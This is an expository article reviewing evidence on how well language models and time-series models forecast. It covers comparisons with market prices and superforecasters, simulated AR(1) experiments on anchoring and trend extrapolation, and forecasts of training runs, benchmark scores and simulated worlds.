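Good Judgment also summarises a *Financial Times* back-test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 decision, the system relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. Good Judgment contrasts this with the September 2025 decision, when the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance and the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but a correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 over a market price of 92%.

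### Information that the price lacks

A forecast that is less accurate than the market price may still be useful. As with the share-price forecasts in LEAF, its departures from the price may contain some information but be too large, and shrinking them could then beat the market. A better test is whether the best combination of the forecast and the price is more accurate than the price alone.

The June 2026 preprint runs this test. It is signed by Vaticinus Research, names no individuals, and states that its authors develop forecasting systems. The method has three steps:

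1. Fit a logistic regression, which turns its inputs into a probability, that predicts the outcomes from the price alone.
2. Fit it again with the model's forecast as a second input.
3. Measure how much the average log-likelihood rises. This is the average logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to what actually happened.

The regression fits a weight to the forecast, so a model isn't penalized for moving too far in the right direction. Adding a second input improves the fit to past data even if the input is random numbers. With N questions, this spurious gain averages 1/(2N), or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28, and the preprint subtracts it from every result.

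The average gain after the correction was 0.0012 across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, which included 370,972 forecasts from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. This means the probability given to the actual outcome rose by about 0.1%. The gain did not grow with newer models, and the estimated trend is slightly negative. A check on the July 2024 round that fit the regression on half of the questions and scored it on the other half also found almost no gain.

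For 23 superforecasters in that round, the corrected gain was 0.091, which raises the probability given to the actual outcome by almost 10%. The preprint reports a ratio of about 75 to 1 between people and models. Its more careful comparison, which uses the same 56 questions for both groups, gives a gap of 0.087, but the confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.177.

The ratio probably overstates the difference in skill, because the preprint appears to use the older price as its reference. On its 56 questions, that price has a Brier score of 0.131 and the superforecaster median has 0.087, so the superforecasters lead by 0.044. Dominus used the due-date price, which is ten days newer, on almost the same questions and found a lead of 0.0173, about 60% smaller. The superforecasters could look up newer prices while they worked, but the baseline models had no tools for that.

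Systems that do their own research look slightly better. Entries from outside teams, many of which use search and other tools, had an average gain of 0.0040, but this falls to almost zero without their single best round. Murphy's agent, which searches the web and sees the price, scored 2.3 index points above the price on 200 market questions, but the difference is not statistically significant. The preprint presents it as a hypothesis that research adds information and a larger model does not.

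These results apply to questions with a good market price. A planner who wants the probability that a particular supplier will fail usually has no market to consult, so a model could still be useful there even if it would add nothing to a market price.

### Matching people is a different test

The best evidence for skill on market questions comes from comparisons with people. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that models would match superforecasters on these questions in August 2026. According to Dominus, Cassi passed their score slightly sooner, on 29 June. The institute considers this significant because such questions often need judgement about one-off events. One anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters.

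Cassi's score shows that it forecast about as well as the superforecasters, relative to the prices of its own questions, but not how much either of them added to those prices. If Cassi and the superforecasters had all submitted the market price, they would have tied at 72.26 without adding anything. A model can also be less accurate than the superforecasters and still improve on the price if it uses information that traders have missed.

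The comparison with people also depends on the difficulty adjustment, since Cassi answered none of the superforecasters' questions. On market questions, the adjustment assumes that forecasters can improve on the price equally well on easy and hard questions. But Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the price when the market is least certain. However, reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full set changed their score by only 0.0006, so the failure of this assumption does not explain the result.

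Metaculus runs a fairer test, in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions during the same months. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions and a team of ten professionals answered 99 of them. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. To compare with the professionals, they chose a team of ten bots based on results on the other questions, so that no bot was chosen for being lucky on the questions used in the comparison.

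The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that each team gave to the actual outcome. A score of −1 means that the bots' probability was about 1% lower than the professionals'. The bots' scores have improved sharply:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
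| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The difference between the teams was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and so was the bots' improvement since spring. In spring, the confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest advantage for the professionals would have been easy to miss. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

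Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, better than the best bot alone at −4.51, but performance fell as weaker bots joined. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a naive baseline. The model is told to give the outcome "if nothing changed" and reminded that good forecasters give it extra weight, since the world usually changes slowly. Metaculus publishes no score for a rule that always predicts no change. Such a rule might do well on a question like whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a certain date in March.

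The spring results also include 21 questions with numerical answers, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots beat the professionals on these by 3.47 points, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small groups. The tournament did not include the obvious baseline for Tesla's deliveries, a seasonal naive forecast with a range based on past changes.

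## Controlled experiments on anchoring and trend

On a real series, nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecast would have been, so a large error may come from a poor forecaster or from bad luck. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the series from a rule they choose, which lets them calculate the best forecast and compare a model's answer with it.

### Recovering the rule behind a forecast

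Most of these experiments generate series with the AR(1), the rule that served as the benchmark for economic forecasts, here with an average of zero and a random shock at every step:

x(t+1) = ρ × x(t) + shock

The series is pure noise at ρ = 0 and a random walk at ρ = 1. The best forecast h steps ahead is ρ^h × x(t).

The no-change forecast amounts to setting ρ to 1 for every series. This adds an error of (1 − ρ) × x(t), and x(t) has a variance of s²/(1 − ρ²), where s is the standard deviation of the shocks. One step ahead, the forecast's expected squared error is therefore 2/(1 + ρ) times the best possible one. That ratio is 2 at ρ = 0, 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and 1 at ρ = 1. When ρ is below 0.5, even always forecasting zero is more accurate.

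A researcher can estimate the ρ that a forecaster's answers imply by fitting a straight line that predicts many forecasts from the latest values. If one-step forecasts rise by 0.8 for each unit that the latest value rises, the implied ρ is 0.8, whatever explanation the model gives. For forecasts h steps ahead, the slope estimates ρ^h, so the researcher takes the h-th root. An implied ρ above the true one means that the forecasts stay too close to the latest value.

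### Large and small models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave six language models a forecasting task based on an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues had run with people. They generated 100 series for each of six values of ρ from 0 to 1, with a shock standard deviation of 20. Each model saw a chart of the first 40 values and forecast the next two. They then revealed one more value and asked again, for five rounds in all.

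In one-step-ahead forecasts, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an implied ρ close to the true one at every setting. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash had an implied ρ that was significantly too high, especially when the true ρ was low. People make the same mistake. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current models.

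The large models also overstated ρ in two variations of the experiment, but neither result is as damaging as it seems. In the first, they forecast five steps ahead, and the implied ρ is the fifth root of the forecast's slope on the latest value, so a tiny slope can imply a large ρ. If the true ρ is 0.2, the best forecast has a slope of 0.0003. A forecast with a slope of 0.01 implies a ρ of 0.40, twice the true one, but this slope typically changes the forecast by only about 0.2, in a series with shocks of 20.

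In the second variation, the prompt gave the equation and said that ρ lay between 0 and 1. This made the large models' one-step forecasts worse, though the same information had made no difference to people. Some of the decline may be reasonable. When the true ρ is 0, an estimate from 40 values has a standard error of about 0.16, so a forecaster who rules out negative values and considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely would use a ρ of about 0.14 on average. A higher average would be a bias.

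### Revisions that go too far

A second regression compares two forecasts of the same value. The forecaster predicts x(t+1) once at time t−1 and again at time t, after seeing one more value. The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the outcome minus the second forecast:

error = a + b × revision

Suppose a forecaster raises its forecast from 10 to 30 after a high new value, and the outcomes then average 20. The revision is +20 and the average error (outcome minus forecast) is −10, so b is −0.5, and the revision was twice as large as it should have been. The coefficient b is negative when a forecaster overreacts to new values and positive when it underreacts.

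Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran this regression on forecasts from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The model received the series as numbers instead of a chart and was prompted to forecast the change from the latest value. The table gives the model's b under three conditions, next to the b of a no-change forecast, −(1 − ρ)/2.

| True ρ | No-change forecast | Qwen3 | Qwen3, warned about the bias | Qwen3, fine-tuned |
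|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model overreacts most when movements are short-lived, as people do. On such series it was barely better than the no-change forecast. At ρ = 0, past values don't help predict future ones, so the best forecast is always zero, but Qwen3's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, close to the series' own 20. Its expected squared error was therefore about 20² + 18.9² = 757, compared with 800 for the no-change forecast and 400 for the best one.

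The bottom row needs a different explanation. On a random walk, a forecast that stays at the last value has a b of zero, so Qwen3's −0.260 must come from its departures from that value. Repeating the latest change would give −0.25, but the regression would then explain 25% of the variation in the errors, and it explained only 8%. Adding random noise to the last value would also give a similar b, because the noise raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount. Noise with a standard deviation of about 13 fits both the −0.260 and the 8%. LEAF's share-price forecasts without news showed the same pattern.

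### Prompting and fine-tuning

Telling Qwen3 that it was a sophisticated rational investor left b almost unchanged. Defining extrapolation bias in the prompt and telling the model to avoid it helped more, but b stayed significantly negative at every ρ.

Gao and colleagues then trained the model on about 30,000 examples in which the correct answer was the best forecast. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, usually less than 1% of the model's size. The training cost a few hundred dollars. Afterwards b was close to zero and no longer statistically significant at any ρ. At ρ = 0, the standard deviation of the one-step forecasts fell from 18.9 to 4.0, which lowers the expected squared error to about 416, 4% above the minimum.

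Fine-tuning did not fully correct the forecasts, however. At ρ = 0, the right two-step forecast is always zero, but the fine-tuned model's forecasts still had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 12. This noise also makes the revisions vary for reasons unrelated to the errors, which pulls b towards zero and makes the correction look slightly better than it is. The test series followed the same rule as the training series, and none of them had a trend, so the experiment does not show whether the training would help or hurt on series with a trend.

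Gao and colleagues also tried the method on real shares, giving Qwen3 the last twelve monthly returns of S&P 500 companies, without names or dates, and asking for the next one. Qwen3's forecast rose by 0.39 percentage points for each extra point in the latest return. The figure would be 0 for a forecast of no change in price and 1 for a forecast that repeated the last change. Actual returns tended to reverse slightly, falling by 0.05 points for each extra point in the latest return. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, had already found that ChatGPT expected recent returns to continue, even when it saw a price chart instead of numbers.

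After fine-tuning on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, Qwen3's response to the latest return changed from +0.39 to −0.12. This change was in the right direction, but the model's average forecast rose to 2.9% a month, while actual returns averaged 1.1%. Before fine-tuning, its average forecast had been correct.

### When staying near the last value is a mistake

The accuracy of a forecast that stays close to the last value depends on the series. On a series that returns to its average, the forecast overreacts because it treats a temporary movement as permanent. On a random walk, it is the best forecast available. On a series with a lasting trend, it falls short by the slope times the horizon. A forecaster that always stays close to the last value can therefore appear to overreact in one experiment and underreact in another.

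Many series mix lasting and passing movements. One of the nine published experiments that Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated with language models uses a series of this kind. Its level shifts permanently by random amounts, and temporary noise is added on top. Let W be the variance of the permanent shocks divided by that of the temporary ones. The best forecast moves from the previous forecast towards the latest value by the fraction

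2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

The optimal weight on the latest observation depends on W, the variance of permanent shocks divided by the variance of temporary ones. The weight is 0.27 for W = 0.1 and 0.62 for W = 1. As permanent shocks dominate, it approaches 1, which gives the no-change forecast. People tend to adjust their forecasts too much when W is small and too little when it is large. Across the nine experiments, the models usually reproduced the direction of human biases but not the spread of human answers.

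Psychologists use "anchoring" in a narrower sense. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a wheel of fortune landed on 10 or 65, and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated this with other questions and pairs of numbers on six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The higher number usually raised a model's average estimate, by amounts that varied widely between models. Larger models may be less susceptible. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions on beliefs that Bini and colleagues asked, one of which tested anchoring.

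These studies are weak evidence about time series forecasting, because the number on the wheel is irrelevant to the answer, while the last value of a series is usually the most useful number in the prompt. A model could ignore the wheel and still forecast too close to the last value.

### How much of a measured trend to extend

A forecast that extends less than the full trend looks like an anchoring error, but some caution about the trend makes a forecast more accurate. Take again the random walk with drift m and shocks of standard deviation s, where the average of T past changes estimates the drift with a variance of s²/T. If a forecaster extends a fraction c of that measured slope over h steps, the expected squared error is

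hs² + h² × [(1 − c)²m² + c²s²/T]

The first term in the brackets is the cost of extending too little, and the second is the cost of extending noise. Setting c = 0 gives the no-change forecast and c = 1 the mean-drift forecast. The error is lowest at

c = m² / (m² + s²/T)

For m = 1, s = 3 and T = 25, the best fraction is 1/1.36, or 0.74. The best fraction is the same at every horizon. Five steps ahead, it gives an expected squared error of 51.6, compared with 54 for the mean-drift forecast and 70 for the no-change forecast.

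The curve is symmetric around its lowest point, so any fraction between 0.47 and 1 gives a smaller error than extending the whole slope. In this example, a forecaster who always extends half of the measured trend forecasts too low on average but is still more accurate than one who extends all of it. Reducing the fraction increases the error only once it is below the best value.

The best fraction falls to 0.50 with only nine past changes and rises to 0.92 with 100. In practice m is unknown, but the best fraction can be roughly estimated as 1 − s²/(T × a²), where a is the measured slope and negative results are set to zero. If the measured slope in the example were exactly 1, this estimate would be 0.64.

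### Slope tracking in a time-series foundation model

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, measured how much of a trend a time-series foundation model extends. Cherif generated twelve series at each of three noise levels, each combining a known trend, a seasonal cycle and random noise. The slope-tracking ratio is the slope of the forecast over the next 24 steps divided by the true slope. A ratio of 1 means the forecast has the correct slope, and 0 means it is flat.

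| Method | Linear trend | Trend that flattens out | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.019 | 1.341 | 0.982 |
| Theta | 0.655 | 1.161 | 0.670 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.796 | 0.485 | 0.359 |

Exponential smoothing estimates the level and slope of a series, updates both after each new value, and extends the latest slope in a straight line. Despite its name, it does not assume exponential growth. Theta, another classical method, extends only part of the trend by design. Chronos-Bolt-small is a small version of Amazon's Chronos.

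Chronos's ratio of 0.796 on linear trends is not comparable to the best fraction of 0.74 in the example above. In Cherif's series, the values scatter around a fixed trend line and the noise does not accumulate, so the slope is much easier to measure. With 26 values, a slope of 1 and a scatter of 3, the best fraction is about 0.99, so noise alone is unlikely to justify a ratio as low as 0.796.

A forecaster might also extend only part of a trend's slope because trends can end. If a trend has a one-in-five chance of stopping immediately, extending 0.8 of the slope minimizes expected squared error. Chronos was trained on real series, in which trends often end, so extending less than the full slope may be sensible on average even though Cherif's linear trends never stop. This explanation works less well for exponential trends, where Chronos extended barely a third of the slope. It also does not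 explain the results for trends that flatten out. Extending less of the slope should improve forecasts there, but Chronos was further from the true slope than exponential smoothing, which overshot.

The exponential curves were probably mild. A method that extends a straight line can track 98% of the slope only if the curve bends little over 24 steps or its slope estimate happens to be too steep. Steeper growth would be a harder test for both methods.

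Cherif compared six methods on 36 real-world series from 19 datasets. Chronos had the lowest average scaled error, at 1.187, against 1.337 for Theta, 1.439 for the seasonal naive forecast, 1.656 for exponential smoothing and 2.159 for the mean-drift forecast. Its advantage depended on the strength of the trend, which Cherif measured as the share of non-seasonal variation that the trend explains.

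| Average scaled error | Weaker trends | Stronger trends |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.982 | 1.393 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.134 | 1.744 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.671 | 1.641 |
| Mean-drift | 2.267 | 2.052 |

Chronos was significantly better than exponential smoothing on weaker trends (p = 0.002) but not on stronger ones (p = 0.181). Exponential smoothing did better on monthly milk production, with an error 38% lower, and slightly better on airline passengers. Both series rise steadily and have a regular yearly cycle. The mean-drift forecast was the most accurate on exchange rates, followed by Chronos. Much of exponential smoothing's poor average on weaker trends comes from two datasets with very large errors, one of them electricity demand.

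Cherif recommends choosing between the methods by the strength of the trend. But on unseen datasets, a rule that did this automatically was no better than always using Chronos. The study tested only two small versions of Chronos and did not include TimesFM or Moirai.

### Prompted language models on rising series

Cherif's ratios do not apply to prompted language models. Few studies directly test these models on simulated trends, and none seems to report a slope-tracking ratio. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, GPT-3 outperformed the fitted models overall on a set of simple artificial patterns, but it did worse on exponential growth than on most of the others.

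In the closest test, Merrill and colleagues gave 27 to 30 models 60 days of unlabelled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. On series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly, more capable models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of +0.61 between capability and accuracy. On simulated epidemics, more capable models were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.62. They detected the exponential growth and raised the upper end of their forecast ranges to follow it, but the growth then stopped.

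This is the opposite of trend shrinkage, but the experiment includes only exponential growth that is about to end. Running the published equations with mid-range settings gives a peak in new infections on about day 67, one week after the data in the prompt end, because the disease is running out of people to infect. The shortest forecast was for 30 days ahead, so extending the growth was bound to fail. Merrill and colleagues did not test a series in which the growth continued, and a model that extends exponential growth in full might do very well on one.

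They also compared four versions of Llama 3.1: the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models, each with and without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. All four forecast by continuing the numbers, as in LLMTime. On straight-line series without a drop, their typical errors 210 days ahead were similar, between 5.3 and 6.4. On the epidemics, the typical error rose from 190 for the smaller model without assistant training to 23,000 for the larger one with it. The study gives no error for a straight-line or no-change forecast, so the linear results show that the four versions performed consistently, but not whether they beat these baselines.

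Real epidemics produced both kinds of failure. Merrill and colleagues had models forecast 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, each starting from the late-summer low. Sixteen weeks ahead, the typical forecast fell far short of the seasonal rise. Actual cases exceeded the models' median forecast 90% of the time, and they exceeded the 90th-percentile forecast 79% of the time, when they should have done so only 10% of the time. The more capable models set their upper ranges too low less often, but they still had worse average scores, partly because a few of them overshot enormously.

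A model can overshoot even after identifying that a trend might end. Claude Opus 4.6 identified currency reform as something that could stop the inflation when it forecast Brazilian prices from the 1980s, but it still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times the outcome.

Researchers could easily test whether a model is sensibly cautious or anchored by simulating random walks with different drifts, asking the model for forecasts, and regressing the forecast change on the measured slope. For drifts of about 1, as in the earlier example, a coefficient near 0.74 would be close to ideal, while one near zero would mean the model is repeating the last value. The same test on exponential series would need some that keep growing and some that stop, in known proportions, because the best forecast depends on how often growth ends.

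## Relying on model forecasts in strategic planning

Someone deciding whether to build a factory or fund a research programme needs forecasts that reach years ahead, but the evidence so far covers much shorter periods. LEAF's price and weather forecasts reach seven days, LiveMacroEval's agents estimate figures due within weeks, and most ForecastBench outcomes so far fall within a few months. BISTRO's back-tests extend to a year.

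A longer horizon also makes the estimate of the trend more important. When a mean-drift forecast of a random walk looks as many steps ahead as there are past changes, such as ten years ahead from ten yearly changes, half of its expected squared error comes from estimating the trend and half from future shocks. The no-change forecast ignores the trend, so it is easy to beat on a steadily growing series.

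Long horizons also make track records slow to build. A team that makes a three-year forecast every year will have eight scored outcomes after ten years, equivalent to about three independent outcomes because the forecast periods overlap. By then, the company that made the language model will have replaced it several times. Trend breaks also become more likely over longer horizons. A trend with a 10% chance of breaking in any year has a 41% chance of breaking within five years.

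AI progress has all of these features, and researchers have scored forecasts of it at levels from single training runs to whole industries.

### How people's forecasts of AI progress fared

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which studied long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, and language models scored well above expectations on tests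 of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of predictions about AI with events and finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else was too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

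The clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. In August 2025, Todd forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most other forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

One reason Todd gives for these misses is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. If both trends are equally likely, the midpoint minimises the expected squared error, but it is wrong whichever trend continues. Two scenarios with a probability for each would be more useful to a planner.

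Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by a steady number of percentage points, but a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The naive rules also require a choice of scale for measuring gains. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, FrontierMath's best score was 2% just before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% just after it. The best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025. The table shows forecasts for 2026 that repeat the 2025 gain, once in percentage points and once in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score p.

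| Start of the 2025 trend | Forecast for end of 2026, in points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before o3 (2%) | 79% | 96% |
| After o3 (24%) | 57% | 60% |

The no-change forecast would have been 41%. Three of these four trend forecasts were far too low and the fourth was about right, but nobody could have known at the time which one to trust. A forecaster needs a reason from outside the series to choose among them, and a language model might help find one.

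People did better over shorter periods. In a survey that asked for the state of AI at the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right, according to Epoch AI. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The survey's largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. These errors would all be small compared with those of the no-change forecast. OSWorld started at 24.5%, so the survey has a skill score of 0.74 on it, even though its forecast was 12.6 points too low. A forecast that predicts growth but underestimates it always beats the no-change forecast.

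People's ranges were poor as well. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027. For an example question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half of them can contain the answer.

### Forecasting training runs

AI developers forecast progress on a much smaller scale whenever they decide whether to continue a training run. A run produces a curve, usually of the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model learns. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind LiveMacroEval) collected 682 real language-model training runs. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run and forecast eight later points. The prompted language models also saw the run's settings, a description and parts of the code.

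The table gives each method's error divided by that of the no-change forecast. Loss curves come from pretraining and fine-tuning. Reward curves are much noisier and come mostly from reinforcement learning, where the model earns points for good answers.

| Error relative to no-change | Loss curves | Reward curves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (prompted) | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 (prompted) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
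| LC-PFN, a network built for learning curves | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompted) | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Power-law curve fitted to the run | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Chronos-2 (time-series foundation model) | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (time-series foundation model) | 1.46 | 1.39 |

On loss curves, a low ratio is easy to achieve because losses fall by design. LC-PFN, which gets no information about the individual run except its curve, did almost as well as the best language models. The time-series foundation models did worse than a simple power law, probably because they do not encode the fact that a loss falls steeply at first and then levels off. On reward curves, the two best language models had a real advantage, and about a third of Claude Opus 5's lead over the best curve fitter came from the description and code.

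Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the no-change forecast on rewards because it predicted too much improvement. In 49% of cases, its central forecast was outside the range of rewards the run ever reached, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 30 runs in which the reward kept rising, Gemini was the only model whose forecasts were not significantly too low. An optimistic forecaster will look excellent during a boom, so a planner should not choose a model based on its record in a single boom.

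The language models beat the curve fitter by the most when little of the run was visible. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs, varying the share of each run shown. All errors in the next table are relative to the error of a no-change forecast made with 20% of the run shown.

| Share of the run seen | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
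| No-change | – | 5.99 | 2.80 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| LC-PFN | – | – | 2.13 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.57 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

With 5% of a training run visible, Claude Opus 5 had less than a third of LC-PFN's error, but with half of the run visible, their errors were equal. The model's general knowledge of training evidently makes up for missing data and is no longer needed once enough data arrive. This is encouraging for strategic questions, which often come with short histories, although thousands of published training runs resemble each other far more than national economies or new industries do.

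Giving the models examples of similar runs helped more than letting them work as agents. Adding the complete curves of three related past runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%, while adding three random runs cut it by 3%. A numerical network given the same three related curves did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the benefit came from finding good comparison runs. Using agents with code and a literature search cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and changed the skill score by at most 0.11.

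### Changes that the past data do not show

A plan depends heavily on changes that have not yet affected the numbers. Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models can forecast the effects of such changes. They trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the visible 20% of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss. Both were right on all 36 pairs that differed in this way, while picking the run that was ahead at the time was right on 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the size of the effect well, forecasting a loss 0.098 higher against a measured difference of 0.116.

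The models were much less successful at predicting unannounced changes. In a test of 100 runs that later failed and 200 healthy ones, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time when the failure was 2% of the run away, and 61% to 67% of the time when it was 10% away. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best language model caught 36% of failures, and a simpler method based on curve statistics caught 41%.

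Perhaps the closest test to forecasting AI progress with a language model is forecasting the results of AI research agents, which try to improve a program or model. The curve to be forecast is an agent's best score so far. On 47 tasks, no forecaster beat the no-change forecast for a single agent's curve. The skill scores were −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.08 for LC-PFN, all statistically indistinguishable from zero. The curves stay flat for long stretches between jumps, and the language models forecast jumps that did not happen.

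The language models did better with many runs of the same task. When they saw the first 20% of each run, both models forecast the median final score with a skill score of about 0.33, the same as a simple statistical rule. They beat the best baseline at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with rank correlations of about 0.7 against 0.54. A planner choosing between projects may need only this ranking. Records on public AI benchmarks also stay flat for a while and then jump, so forecasting the exact month of one record is likely to be harder than forecasting which of several fields will advance most.

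### Forecasting benchmark scores

Organisations often choose an AI model by its benchmark score, implicitly using the score to forecast how the model will do on next year's work. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested how well past scores predict later ones. They ran 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions, on subjects such as patents, medical papers and court cases, and calculated each model's accuracy for every month and year of questions. Forecasters, none of them language models, then predicted accuracy on the next period. Each language model being measured stays the same while the questions get newer, so the series do not track progress from one model to the next.

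| Average miss, in percentage points | One year ahead | One month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| No-change | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

The average of all past scores, which is how people normally report a benchmark, was the worst forecast. One year ahead, only Chronos-2 beat the no-change forecast, by 3%. One month ahead, Chronos-2's error was 23% lower than that of the no-change forecast, and every other method that modelled the series also beat the no-change forecast. Trends explain little of the one-month gain, because simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a flat line at a weighted average of recent values, did nearly as well as Chronos-2. Monthly scores are noisy, so averaging the last few months helps more than extending their slope.

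On LiveCodeBench, a programming test with monthly questions, no method beat the no-change forecast, which missed by 8.5 points on average. Chronos-2 missed by 8.8 points and the average of all past scores by 15.5.

A lower error did not always lead to a better choice of model. The no-change forecast cut the monthly error by 20% compared with the average of past scores, but it picked the best model less often than that average did. When a month's questions are unusually hard, all 19 models do worse, and a forecaster that predicts this shared drop gets a better score even if it has no information about how they rank. Thomas and colleagues found that the no-change forecast's advantage shrank from 20% to 3% once they removed the errors shared by all the models.

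Planners who rely on old data can also keep using the wrong model for years. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the best average past score in all 11 test years, but a version of Qwen3-32B performed best in 10 of them.

### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

Real strategic questions resolve once, years later, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with simulators. They run a simulated world to a certain point, save it, and describe it in a text report. They then restart the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city floods in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the true probability of a flood is 30%, and a forecast of 40% has an excess Brier score of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01, where zero is the best possible score.

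Researchers tested 24 language models on three simulators: Micropolis, an open version of the city-building game SimCity; FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five civilisations compete; and Starsim, which models epidemics. The baselines use other simulated worlds of the same kind. To forecast a number, the baseline adds the average change in those worlds to the current value, which makes it a mean-drift forecast.

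| World | Forecast | Baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Probabilities from 5% to 95% | How often it happened in other cities | 17 of 24 |
| City | Numbers, 3 to 10 game years ahead | Average change in other cities | 11 of 24 |
| Strategy game | Probabilities from 5% to 95% | How often it happened in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game | Numbers, 30 to 150 turns ahead | Average change in other games | 0 of 24 |
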